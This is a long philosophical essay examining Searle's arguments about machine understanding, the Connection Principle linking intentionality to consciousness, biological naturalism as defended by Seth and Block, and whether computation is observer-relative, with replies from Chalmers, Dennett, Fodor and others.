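Searle answers that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that what he attributes can't be just running a program and producing the right output, because those could occur without any understanding. He adds that it's no use for his critics to "feign anesthesia," because cognitive scientists have to assume that minds exist and that we can know about them, just as physicists do with physical objects.

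Searle is right that behavior is evidence of understanding, not understanding itself. But we can't use his assumption to work out which beings have minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of visitors from another planet. If they talked with us intelligently, most of us would say that they understood us, and we wouldn't insist on a brain scan or a post-mortem first. A scan might not help. If it showed an unfamiliar green jelly, we couldn't use Searle's theory to determine whether that jelly could produce understanding.

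Searle could still treat the visitors differently from a robot if no formal program explained their behavior. But this distinction depends on his claim that programs alone can't produce understanding, and gives us no independent reason to believe it. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt drew the opposite conclusion from our knowledge of how machines work. They argued that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can inspect the processes that link the machine's words to what it senses. Searle disputes that those processes amount to understanding.

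### Could evolution favor real understanding?

If a creature could behave exactly as if it understood without understanding, why did our ancestors evolve real understanding? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that natural selection could not have favored real understanding over a perfect imitation. A predator would be just as likely to catch someone who understood a warning as someone who only behaved that way, and potential mates wouldn't notice a difference either. The encyclopedia suggests that there may be no real difference between the two.

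But natural selection acts only on variants that exist, and a perfect counterfeit of understanding may not have been among them. Early railways bought steam locomotives because they could pull trains. An electric locomotive with the same strength and running costs would have done just as well, but none were available. Similarly, understanding might have spread because it helped our ancestors behave intelligently. It would then have had real effects, even though a counterfeit could have had the same ones.

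So the argument prevents Searle from using evolution to defend his distinction, though it doesn't show that the distinction is empty. He can't say that real understanding must give us an ability that a counterfeit would lack, because he has already granted that the counterfeit could behave exactly the same way. He also can't say that a species with a long evolutionary history must have real understanding.

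### Does consciousness require living matter?

Some researchers now defend a closer connection between life and the mind than Searle did. *AI and Consciousness*, a draft book by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, groups Searle with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith. All four think conscious AI is at best a distant prospect. The draft also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

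Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), separates intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, from consciousness, which concerns whether it feels like something to be that system. He takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle but uses it for a different claim, that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. The common summary of Searle is therefore closer to Seth's view, though Seth doesn't insist on carbon. He thinks a machine made of something else might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense" alive.

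#### Seth's case for life

Seth argues that brains don't have separate hardware and software. Engineers build computers so that programmers can mostly ignore the physical details of the chips, but evolution had no reason to separate the two. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the firing that carries signals also helps to keep the cell alive. Neurons also signal to one another with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. If Cao is right, surgeons could never replace a whole brain with chips that did exactly the same job.

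Seth also thinks brains use too little energy to correct errors the way computers do. Different computers can run the same program only because each constantly corrects small physical errors, which takes energy. Without that correction, if brains compute at all, their computations probably can't be separated from the tissue that carries them out.

These are good reasons to expect an exact silicon copy of a brain to be extremely difficult to build, but they don't show that consciousness needs one. An artificial heart can pump without using oxygen, even though a natural heart can't. Seth says his arguments make it less plausible that computation is enough for consciousness but don't disprove it.

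Seth then offers a positive reason to connect consciousness with life. On the theory he favors, the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its sensory signals and correcting the guesses when they turn out wrong. Some guesses are about the body, and these mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad. This self-maintenance extends down to individual cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts, whereas a car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself.

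Hunger and fear quite plausibly have a lot to do with staying alive, but this is harder to believe about seeing a yellow station wagon. Even if bodily needs thoroughly shape human experience, a being without such needs might still have experiences, just different ones. Grass also rebuilds its own cells, so rebuilding cells can't be enough for consciousness, and Seth leaves open what else is required.

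Other critics question whether life is the right place to draw the line. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence* describes hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and argues that it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious thing could be made of. A simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, as *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes, so Seth needs to show that the physical difference matters.

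#### Block's case for the brain's way of computing

Block complained in 1980 that Searle relied on intuition, but Block now takes the importance of biology seriously himself. In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), he suggests that consciousness may depend on how the brain carries out its computations as well as on which ones it carries out. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* calls the mechanisms that carry them out "subcomputational." By analogy, two sleeping pills can both make people sleep, while only one gives them a dry mouth because of its chemistry. Consciousness might similarly come from the particular processes in our brains, and be absent from a computer that did the same computations differently.

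Like Searle, Block doesn't seem to think consciousness requires our chemistry. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block in January 2026, said Block was open to the idea that different chemical reactions could support consciousness if they did "the same sort of physiology."

The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* raises the same complaint that critics made about Searle: "Where's the mechanism?" It also asks why the processes beneath the brain's computations shouldn't count as computations too. If they do, a detailed enough program could include them.

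In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel adds two objections. He argues that anyone who accepts that beings made of other materials could be conscious has to explain why computer chips are too different. He also objects to the idea that a computer could have all our important psychological abilities and still lack consciousness, because consciousness would then have no important psychological role. The sleeping pills illustrate this problem too, since a dry mouth doesn't help anyone sleep. Block could reply that consciousness has a role in us that something else would play in the computer, but he would then face Searle's difficulty of explaining how anyone could tell the two apart.

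Seth and Block are both arguing about consciousness, and their arguments may not apply to intentionality. Block told Carroll that he is always talking about "phenomenal consciousness", which is what an experience feels like. He distinguishes this from "access consciousness", in which information is available for reasoning, making decisions and reporting. He thinks machines may have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Such a machine could use the information that it is raining to decide whether to take an umbrella, but it would feel nothing. Block's argument would count against the machine believing that it is raining only if belief requires the capacity to feel.

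## Must a being with intentionality be capable of consciousness?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle argues that belief requires a capacity for consciousness. By consciousness he means awareness of any kind, which begins when we wake up and lasts until we fall into a dreamless sleep or a coma, and he counts dreams as a form of it. If he is right, a machine that could never be conscious doesn't believe that it is raining, even if it uses information about the rain to decide whether to take an umbrella.

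Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, points out that Searle makes two claims. The first is that only a being that could have conscious thoughts can have thoughts at all. The second, which Searle calls the Connection Principle, is that every intentional state must itself be one that could become conscious. The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa, since a person who is conscious all day might still have some thoughts that could never become conscious. The first claim is the one that matters for machines. The Connection Principle also conflicts with much of what linguists and psychologists say about people.

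### Why the Chinese room doesn't settle this

The man in the Chinese room is conscious the whole time, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. At most, his case shows that running a program isn't enough for understanding, even when a conscious person runs it. It doesn't show whether something could understand Chinese without being conscious. Searle keeps the two issues apart in his reply to commentators on a 1990 article, where he uses the Chinese room only against programs and relies on a separate argument for the Connection Principle.

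In *Intentionality*, Searle had analyzed beliefs and desires mostly without mentioning consciousness. He later came to think that cognitive scientists were making a serious mistake by separating them from consciousness. Many functionalists admitted that they couldn't explain what experiences feel like, but they thought they could still explain beliefs, because a belief needn't feel like anything. In the abstract of his 1990 article, which Harnad (1990) circulated to potential commentators in *Searle on Consciousness*, Searle called the neglect of consciousness a bigger mistake than overestimating the computer metaphor. Consciousness also gave him a way to distinguish brain states that are about something from those that aren't, which he had lacked in his earlier work.

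### The argument from aspectual shape

A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, perhaps because he has never heard of H2O. The liquid is the same, but he thinks of it only as water. Searle uses the term "aspectual shape" for the way a state represents its object. Aspectual shape explains why the substitution test works on reports of beliefs and desires. George IV, for example, thought of Scott as Scott and not as the author of *Waverley*.

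The argument for the Connection Principle goes roughly as follows:

1. Some unconscious states are literally about things. A man in a dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
2. Any state that is literally about something has an aspectual shape, which must matter to the person who has the state.
3. Facts about behavior or neurons don't amount to having one aspectual shape and not another.
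4. While the man is in a dreamless sleep, his unconscious beliefs consist of nothing but states of his neurons.
5. So his belief can have an aspectual shape only in the sense that his brain could produce a conscious thought with that shape.

Searle supports the third step by noting that anyone looking for water is also looking for H2O. If asked, the man might say he doesn't want H2O. But his answer helps only if we already know what he means by "water" and "H2O", and Searle thinks we could always interpret his words in more than one way. Even if a perfect science of the brain gave us a "brain-o-scope" that could detect the desire for water, we would still be relying on a law that connects a pattern of neural firing with that desire. A description of the pattern alone wouldn't mention wanting anything.

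The conclusion allows for thoughts that a person can't in fact bring to mind because of repression or brain damage. Searle compares unconscious beliefs to a bottle of poison on a shelf, which is still poison because of what it could do, even though it isn't poisoning anyone.

The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the conclusion. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but thinks this argument fails. Searle holds that neurons cause conscious thoughts, including their aspectual shapes, so neurons may produce aspectual shape even if a description of them leaves it out. If they can produce it in someone awake, they might also produce it in someone asleep, even if the thought could never become conscious. Searle could insist that only the kind of neural activity that produces consciousness can produce aspectual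 shape, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

Kriegel raises the related question of what gives a conscious thought about rabbits its aspectual shape. If it's a natural relation between neurons and rabbits, unconscious states might stand in that relation too. If it's nothing natural, Searle has given up on explaining the mind as part of nature. Searle would presumably reply that consciousness is natural and itself supplies the shape. That's possible, but he doesn't explain how.

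Searle's critics also face a difficulty. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* appeals to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. A theory of this kind might explain why a state is about water and not food, since drinking kept our ancestors alive. It's harder to see how it could distinguish a state about water from one about H2O, because any ancestor who drank water also drank H2O.

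### Unconscious rules in language and vision

Searle calls unconscious states that could become conscious "shallow" and those that couldn't, even in principle, "deep". The Connection Principle implies that there are no deep unconscious intentional states, though cognitive scientists had proposed many of them.

One example is the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal horizontal lines lie one above the other between two lines that converge toward the top. The upper line looks longer. On a standard explanation, the viewer unconsciously follows a rule that converging lines indicate distance, infers that the upper line is farther away, and then infers that it must be larger. No one can become aware of making these inferences, and Searle says that no one makes them. On his view, the brain works in such a way that the upper line looks farther away and larger, and no further mental process is involved.

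He compares these explanations with the old account that plants turn toward the sun because they want to survive. We now know that a hormone called auxin turns the leaves, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival is now explained as an effect of the turning instead of a goal that causes it. Searle wants cognitive science to make the same change, and he gives an example whose mechanism is fairly well known. When you keep your eyes on the road in a bouncing car, your eyeballs move to cancel out the movements of your head. Fluid moving in your inner ear sets off signals that travel through the brain stem to the eye muscles. Nothing in your head needs to represent a rule for this to happen, even though you seem to be following one unconsciously.

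Searle's most controversial target was the American linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children learn languages so easily because they are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages. Searle agreed that children have an inborn device that restricts which languages they can learn, but denied that it contains rules they unconsciously follow. He pointed out that we can't see infrared light, and no one explains this by saying that we obey the rule "If it is infrared, don't see it".

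Chomsky replied that if the best theory of how people use language includes such rules, we have as much reason to believe in them as in anything else a good theory describes. This is a reasonable scientific standard, and the infrared example is a weak objection to it, since a rule against seeing infrared explains nothing. Linguists' rules can predict how people will judge sentences they have never heard. But the eye reflex also works for new head movements, and it can adjust when someone puts on magnifying glasses. So good predictions don't by themselves show that the brain represents the rule that describes what it does. Linguists also need some evidence about how the brain produces these judgments, whether or not anyone could become conscious of that process.

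Searle was somewhat surprised to find that his view favored connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple connected units. Such a network can turn meaningful input into meaningful output without any rules or inferences in between. He didn't conclude that the network itself would mean anything by its output.

### A machine that could never be conscious

Block objects that there could be an "intentional zombie", a being with beliefs and desires but no consciousness. Searle replies by imagining a zombie built to look for water. We could program it to say that it wants water but doesn't want H2O. But he asks what would make the zombie mean by these words what we mean by them. He borrows an argument from W. V. O. Quine that behavior always fits more than one interpretation. Searle thinks there is still a fact about which interpretation is right for a conscious person but no such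 fact for the zombie, so the zombie's states have no definite aspectual shape and aren't about anything.

This requirement rules out more than the Chinese room argument does. It also rules out a machine that is supposed to have thoughts because of its special circuits rather than its program, unless those circuits also make it capable of consciousness. It doesn't show that no machine could be conscious.

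A being without aspectual shapes might still be worth describing in terms of information. Kriegel considers a fish that detects a whale and flees. The fish's brain state carries information about the whale, which explains why it flees, but there may be no fact about whether the state represents a whale or a collection of attached whale parts. The fish would behave the same either way. If a robot's states were like this, we could predict and explain its behavior without attributing beliefs to it in Searle's sense. Kriegel notes that one might say the same about people's unconscious states, which would mean that the sleeping man doesn't literally believe anything about Denver.

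### What does "could become conscious" mean?

Searle considers people who, when they want water, are in the same brain state as we are when we want it. They look for water, but they can never become aware of wanting it. They aren't ill, since their brains are built that way. Their desire seems unable to become conscious. Searle answers that it could, because the same brain state causes conscious desires in the rest of us and something must be blocking it in them.

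Block (1990), in *Consciousness and accessibility*, uses this answer to argue against Searle. In some dialects of English, "finger" is pronounced with a hard "g" but "singer" isn't. Speakers seem to follow a rule that words formed from verbs ending in "ng" don't get the hard "g". If they are told that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will pronounce "blinger" like "singer", though hardly any of them know the rule. Block imagines people who have the same brain state but are aware of using the rule. By Searle's reasoning, something must be blocking that awareness in actual speakers, so their rule could in principle become conscious and Searle has no objection to it.

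This is a good objection, because Searle can't reply that our brains aren't built to make us aware of the rule. He said the same about the people who want water. If he drops the idea of a blockage, he has to deny that those people want water, even though their brains and behavior are the evidence he would normally use.

Block also asks which kind of consciousness Searle means. If he means access consciousness, two states could be exactly alike in themselves, yet only one would count as mental, because it was better connected to the parts of the brain that control speech. That seems a poor reason to deny that the other represents anything. If Searle means what an experience feels like, Block asks how he knows that deep unconscious states don't feel like anything. Block cites an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett in which people heard a different recording in each ear but attended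 to only one. They could report very little about the other recording, yet it affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the one they attended to. Perhaps some part of the brain experienced the content of the unattended recording but couldn't pass that information to the rest.

Searle replies that only the second sense is consciousness. He adds that Block confuses being unconscious with paying little attention. A driver on "automatic pilot" must be dimly aware of the road, or the car would crash. This reply deals well with the driver but not with the listeners. Still, Block's suggestion about the listeners is speculative. If every supposedly unconscious rule came with an experience of its own, the Connection Principle would be true, but it would give linguists no reason to change their theories.

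Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), say they can't find a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. A linguist can consciously think about a rule of grammar, so a thought with that content can be conscious. If this is all Searle requires, Chomsky can agree with him. To disagree with Chomsky, Searle has to say that the state that guides a child's speech could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always possible, because becoming conscious may change a state so much that it is no longer the same state.

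Fodor and Lepore illustrate this with words on the tip of the tongue. People who can't quite remember a word often guess its first letter and number of syllables correctly, so something in their heads represents the word. On one theory, that representation is active but not active enough to be conscious. Once it is, it has very different effects, such as letting the person say the word. Fodor and Lepore suggest that the unconscious and conscious representations may be two different states, just as a whisper and a shout can have the same content though the whisper could never have been that shout.

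Searle replied in 1994 that there's no mystery about "in principle" (quoted in González-Castán's 1999 paper, *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*). He means it as we do when we call something poison because its causal structure enables it to poison somebody. This is enough to answer Fodor and Lepore, since an unconscious state then only has to be able to cause a conscious one, not become it. But it also makes the connection principle easier to satisfy. For example, a rule in a speaker's brain might, with the help of a linguistics course, cause a conscious thought about that rule. Searle distinguishes being aware of a rule as something one has learned about from being aware of the state that guides one's speech. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that this distinction doesn't solve the problem.

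González-Castán also asks why we should call a brain state an unconscious belief because it can produce a conscious one, when nobody calls a seed an unconscious tree because it can produce a tree. Searle can reply that poison is still poison while it sits on a shelf, and the sleeping man still has his belief in the same way. I think that reply works for the word "belief", but it requires him to give up one of his arguments.

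Searle describes a man who crawls around on the floor because a hypnotist told him to, but who sincerely says he is looking for his watch. Searle accepts that an unconscious intention explains the crawling. Yet on Searle's own account, only neurons that could cause a conscious thought are present at the time. He objected to Chomsky's rules because only neurons are there to do the causing, and this seems equally true of the hypnotized man's intention.

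These objections seriously weaken the Connection Principle, but they do much less to weaken the claim that a being with intentionality must be capable of consciousness. Fodor and Lepore even find it plausible that there can't be intentional zombies. They say that cognitive scientists don't need such zombies, because the unconscious states they study belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time.

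### Dennett: consciousness comes later

Dennett also denies that a being with intentionality must be capable of consciousness. In his review of Searle's book, he calls consciousness "an advanced or derived mental phenomenon, not the foundation of all intentionality". On this view, creatures that aren't conscious can have states that are about things, and consciousness develops out of such states. He takes aspectual shape to be the description under which a person consciously thinks of something, and sees no good reason why there couldn't be unconscious descriptions too.

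Dennett asks us to imagine neurophysiologists studying a spider. They find it natural to say that one state of its nervous system represents where the fly is in the web, another the best route to it, and a third the second-best route. Searle admits he has no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious, and he thinks a system is either conscious or not. So on his view, the scientists may be describing the spider's states correctly if it is conscious, but they are speaking in metaphors if it isn't. Dennett asks how they are supposed to know which they are doing.

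Searle could accept that we don't know whether spiders are conscious. Our ignorance doesn't show that intentionality is independent of consciousness, any more than our ignorance of a fossil animal's color shows that it had none. But the example shows that the description can be equally useful whether or not the spider is conscious. Searle needs a reason to think the description leaves something out if the spider isn't conscious, and he offers the argument from aspectual shape.

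Dennett finds a similar problem in Searle's story about the patient with silicon chips in his brain, who goes blind while his voice reports a red object. Searle concludes that the chips produce behavior without consciousness. Dennett points out that they might instead have produced a second consciousness, which sees the object and is now speaking. Neither the patient nor the surgeons could tell. If having thoughts depends on being capable of consciousness, we also couldn't tell whether the new speaker had any thoughts.

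Searle also suggests that consciousness evolved because it makes us more flexible, sensitive and creative. Dennett replies that if so, the continued flexibility of the patient's body is evidence that something conscious controls it. Searle can avoid outright contradiction by saying that chips might achieve the same flexibility without consciousness. But he can't treat flexible behavior as a sign of consciousness in animals and give it no weight in machines.

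### Phenomenal intentionality

Other philosophers also link intentionality to consciousness but defend the link differently. Searle argues that an unconscious state gets its aspectual shape only from its potential to become conscious. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality start with conscious experience and argue that it is about things by its nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* calls this a "consciousness first" approach and names Brentano and his student Edmund Husserl as forerunners.

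Terence Horgan and John Tienson published an influential statement of the view in 2002. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* quotes their thesis that one kind of intentionality is "constitutively determined by phenomenology alone". Phenomenology here means what experiences are like for the person who has them. "Constitutively" means that an experience has its content in virtue of what it is like, not merely that a law of nature connects the two. Horgan and Tienson give the example of seeing a red pen on a table. The red already looks like the color of an object at a certain place in the room; you don't first have a sensation of red and then interpret it as belonging to a pen. It's hard to imagine having exactly that experience without it seeming to you that a red object is there.

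This argument is more convincing than Searle's, at least for vision, because it explains what consciousness contributes. It also helps with Twin Earth. The twins may have the same experiences, so experience can't determine which liquid they are thinking of. Loar says in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* that what we want to know about a person's thoughts includes how they represent things to her. The twins' thoughts could have the same content in this sense even though their words refer to different liquids.

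There is also a negative argument for the view. Woodward contends that theories based only on the causal roles of states inside a system can't explain why our thoughts have definite contents, and that adding causal links to the world creates new problems. He thinks causal relations alone can't make anything be about anything. This claim is close to Searle's third step, and functionalists will want more than the failure of existing theories before they accept it.

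Some more recent work doesn't require every thought to be potentially conscious. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, suggests that intentionality enters the world with a certain kind of experience and can then be "passed around" to things that have no experience. An unconscious belief might get its content this way, so this view needn't rule out unconscious rules of grammar. A machine without experiences could also have intentionality, but only the borrowed kind. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, note that the assumption that consciousness and intentionality are independent was widespread in recent decades, and that several philosophers now challenge it.

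The hardest cases are thoughts that have little to do with the senses. Believing that a country is a republic may not feel like anything in particular, and two people who believe it may have quite different images or words in mind. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that experience can determine content only if experience and content vary together in the right way, and that no one has shown that they do. They see reason to doubt that experience determines the content of any thoughts outside perception. If they are right, the red pen example gives us reason to think that a machine needs consciousness to see as we do, but not that it needs consciousness to believe that a country is a republic.

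## Is it a fact about a machine that it computes?

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really does run its program and considered whether that is enough for understanding. He questioned that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. He argued that no machine runs a program just because of its physical properties, since someone also has to treat its states as symbols.

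In 1980, Searle hinted that whether something computes depends on how people interpret it. He said that the stomach, at some level of description, runs any number of programs, and that people can treat what goes in and out of it as information. But this was an aside, and he still assumed that an ordinary computer handles symbols in some straightforward sense. By 1990 he considered that assumption a mistake.

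### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle starts from Turing's definition of computing. A Turing machine changes 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s on a tape, and moves the tape one square left or right, as its instructions require. A laptop contains no tape or literal 0s and 1s, only voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. In Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, for example, 4 volts counts as 1 and 7 volts as 0. Searle notes that Block calls such choices conventional, and that Block also describes a gate made from cats, mice and cheese.

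A carburetor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. Pylyshyn suggested, however, that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking. Searle thinks the difference is that we define computers by the 0s and 1s we assign to them, and we can assign those to anything. If so, everything is a digital computer, including the solar system and the state of Kansas.

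Searle adds that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements should match the program's steps. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Putnam had published a similar argument in 1988, with a proof. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains it using a rock and a machine that only switches back and forth between two states, A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. We can therefore label its condition during each of the seven minutes s1 to s7. If "A" means s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" means s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. The same method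 works for longer and more complicated sequences, so the rock seems to run any program that takes no input.

### A gate with two readings

The wall example is hard to take seriously, but a much simpler one makes a similar point. A gate is a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs. Suppose a gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
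|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high can be read as two different logic gates. If high voltage stands for 1, it is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, it is an OR gate, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. An engineer with a perfect voltmeter couldn't tell which it was without knowing what code its users had in mind.

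The gate's physical behavior still allows only a few readings and rules out the rest. An "exclusive or" gate gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, so two of its four rows end in 1 and two end in 0. Our gate has one high output and three low ones. Even if we used a different code on each wire, one row's output would always differ from the other three, so we could never read it as an "exclusive or" gate.

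### What the wall would have done

Chalmers replies that Putnam and Searle match a program only with the states that a rock or wall happens to go through. He argues that to run a program, a system must also be built so that it would have behaved correctly if its inputs or states had been different.

Suppose we replace an AND gate with a plain wire that connects input A to the output and ignores input B. The wire gives the right output for three of the four input combinations, and the wrong one only when A is high and B is low. If that combination never occurs, a record of the wire's behavior will look exactly like a record of the gate's. But the wire still isn't an AND gate, because it would have given the wrong output if the combination had occurred.

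The wall has the same problem, but much worse. Its molecules may match the states WordStar goes through while someone types "cat". If the person had typed "dog", WordStar would have gone through different states, but there is no reason to think the wall's molecules would have changed to match. Even the match with "cat" is a fluke, since a passing truck could have shaken the molecules into some other pattern.

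Chalmers admits that this condition isn't enough. A rock could meet it for any program without inputs if it contained a reliable clock and a dial that stayed wherever someone set it, because the dial would supply extra states to stand for program states that never come up. He therefore adds that a system must have separate parts in different places, and that the parts must affect one another as the program requires. A rock that merely had the right number of states would fail this test. A system rigged to pass would need each part to keep a record of everything that had happened in all the others. With three parts, each record would grow to about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length after 100 steps, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers accepts that such a system is logically possible and that his definition needs some further condition to exclude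 it, but this possibility doesn't support the claim that actual walls run WordStar.

Some critics doubt that what a system would have done can matter so much. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Maudlin, in which part of a machine is idle and somebody blocks its connection to the rest. The machine would now behave differently if it needed that part, but it doesn't, so it runs as before. It's hard to believe that blocking an unused connection could end a conscious experience. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against Chalmers that every open physical system, over a limited time, goes through states that match one run of a program.

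This is a serious difficulty for the claim that running a program produces consciousness. It's a much smaller difficulty for the claim that a machine runs a program, because the gate and the wire differ only in what they would do. Beliefs are probably more like programs than like consciousness in this respect. Someone who believes that it's raining would take an umbrella if she went out, and this is part of what it is for her to believe it, even if she stays in all day.

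### What Searle gave up and what he kept

Searle had stopped relying on the wall example before Chalmers's article appeared. In 1990 he thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he said that the problem wasn't serious, and that running a program requires "a causal structure sufficient to warrant counterfactuals", which are facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. This requirement is essentially Chalmers's condition.

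But Searle thought this made no difference to his main argument, which is that computation is observer-relative however strictly we define it. Without people or other observers, there would still have been mass, molecules and gravity, but no bathtubs, chairs or nice days for a picnic. A rock might have the shape of a chair and be very good to sit on, but it wouldn't function as a chair until somebody used it or thought of it as one. (Dennett thinks that even the functions of bodily organs depend on interpretation.) Searle holds that, in the same way, we could discover patterns in nature that are suitable for computing, but we could not discover that anything in nature computes.

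The gate fits this picture better than the wall does. It meets Chalmers's condition on both readings, since each gives the right output for all four pairs of inputs, whether or not those inputs ever occur. Chalmers can accept this, because on his account the gate is both an AND gate and an OR gate. He agrees that computation is observer-relative in the weak sense that most systems run more than one program and we choose which to talk about, but he denies that we also choose whether a description is accurate.

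Chalmers's reply doesn't refute the gate example, but I don't think the example is enough to establish Searle's conclusion. Suppose each input comes from a sensor on a different door, and the sensor's voltage is high when its door is locked. The gate's output is then high when both doors are locked and low when at least one is unlocked. The gate responds to the doors in the same way whether we call the high voltage 1 or 0, just as choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit changes the number we write down but not how hot it is.

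Much of the disagreement arises because "compute" can mean either having a certain causal pattern or being used by someone to work something out. Searle is right that the second depends on users, but functionalists need only the first. He even grants that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched a text-editing program.

Searle thinks the question of whether the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, any more than the question of whether it is an abacus, so he doesn't conclude that the brain is not a digital computer. In The New York Review of Books, he added that nobody had yet given the question a clear sense, though he wasn't claiming that nobody could. Chalmers's account of what it takes to run a program seems a fair attempt to give it one.

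### Can a program explain what a brain does?

Searle has two further objections to the idea that the brain is a computer. One is that a computer needs a user. When a computer multiplies six by eight, its user interprets the output as a number. If the brain is a computer, Searle asks, who is its user? The brain would seem to need a homunculus, a little person inside the head, and we would then have to explain how the homunculus thinks.

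A standard answer, which Searle attributes to Dennett, is to break the task down into steps that require no intelligence. For example, the machine multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. It adds by converting the numbers into 0s and 1s and following a simple procedure, each step of which only changes one symbol into another. Searle replies that even at the lowest level, the machine's states count as 0s and 1s only because someone treats them that way.

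The names "0" and "1" depend on a user, but high and low voltages cause other high and low voltages whether or not anyone names them. The locked doors, for example, produce a high output even when nobody is watching. If this causal pattern is what matters for computation, the brain doesn't need a user to compute.

Searle's other objection is that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. His word processor, he says, simulates a typewriter better than any AI program simulates a brain, but no sane person concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He is right that a good simulation of something needn't explain how that thing works. But this doesn't count against Chalmers, because a typewriter has none of the inner states that the program goes through. If brains did have the inner causal structure of some program, they would differ from typewriters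 in this respect, which is the relevant one.

Block argues that explanations in terms of a program can be just as genuine as explanations in terms of circuits, even though it might seem that the neurons cause everything and the program causes nothing. He borrows an example from Putnam, in which a round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole that measures one inch from corner to corner. Each side of the hole is only about 0.7 inches long, so a rigid peg can't fit, whatever it's made of. If we described every molecule in the peg and the board, we would probably miss this simple explanation.

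Searle can't easily reject this, because in answer to Kim he counted a piston's solidity as a real cause even though it adds no powers to those of the molecules. A cognitive scientist can say the same about a program and the circuits that run it. Searle would reply that solidity, unlike a program, doesn't depend on an observer, but whether the causal pattern depends on one is the question in dispute. It doesn't follow that the brain runs a program. Block says we can find out only by research whether a description at a given level picks out real laws and explanations.

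### What would follow about minds?

If Searle's argument succeeded, it would quickly refute strong AI. Whether someone is in pain, or believes that it's raining, doesn't depend on how other people describe her. If running a program does depend on that, then having a mind can't just be a matter of running a program. Chalmers (1995) accepts this reasoning, and says that if there were no fact about which programs a system runs, we couldn't use its program to explain any of its objective properties. If the wall example worked, and every object ran every program, the consequences would be worse. According to *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, if the right program were also enough for a mind, then rocks would have minds and each human brain would have infinitely many.

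But the argument couldn't show that machines lack minds. It applies to brains as much as to computers, and brains have minds. A computer might also have a mind because of what its parts physically do, even if it counted as a computer only because people used it as one.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, also denies that symbolic computation is an intrinsic physical process. He says that it requires a conscious being to divide continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful states, and concludes that computation can't produce consciousness. His argument has a similar limit, since it leaves open that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical make-up. The premise that this division requires a conscious being is doubtful, at least if the states need not be meaningful. Engineers design digital circuits so that a slightly wrong voltage has the same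 effect on the next gate as the right one. People choose the design, but once they have built the circuit, it responds in the same way to nearby voltages without anyone's help.

The Chinese room doesn't depend on the argument about walls and gates. The premises of the three-premise argument could all be true even if it were a physical fact which programs a machine runs. The new objection also doesn't apply to the man in the room, because he follows the rules deliberately. Searle says that in such a case the program does explain what happens, whatever observers think. So someone can reject the argument about walls and gates and still accept the Chinese room, or the reverse.

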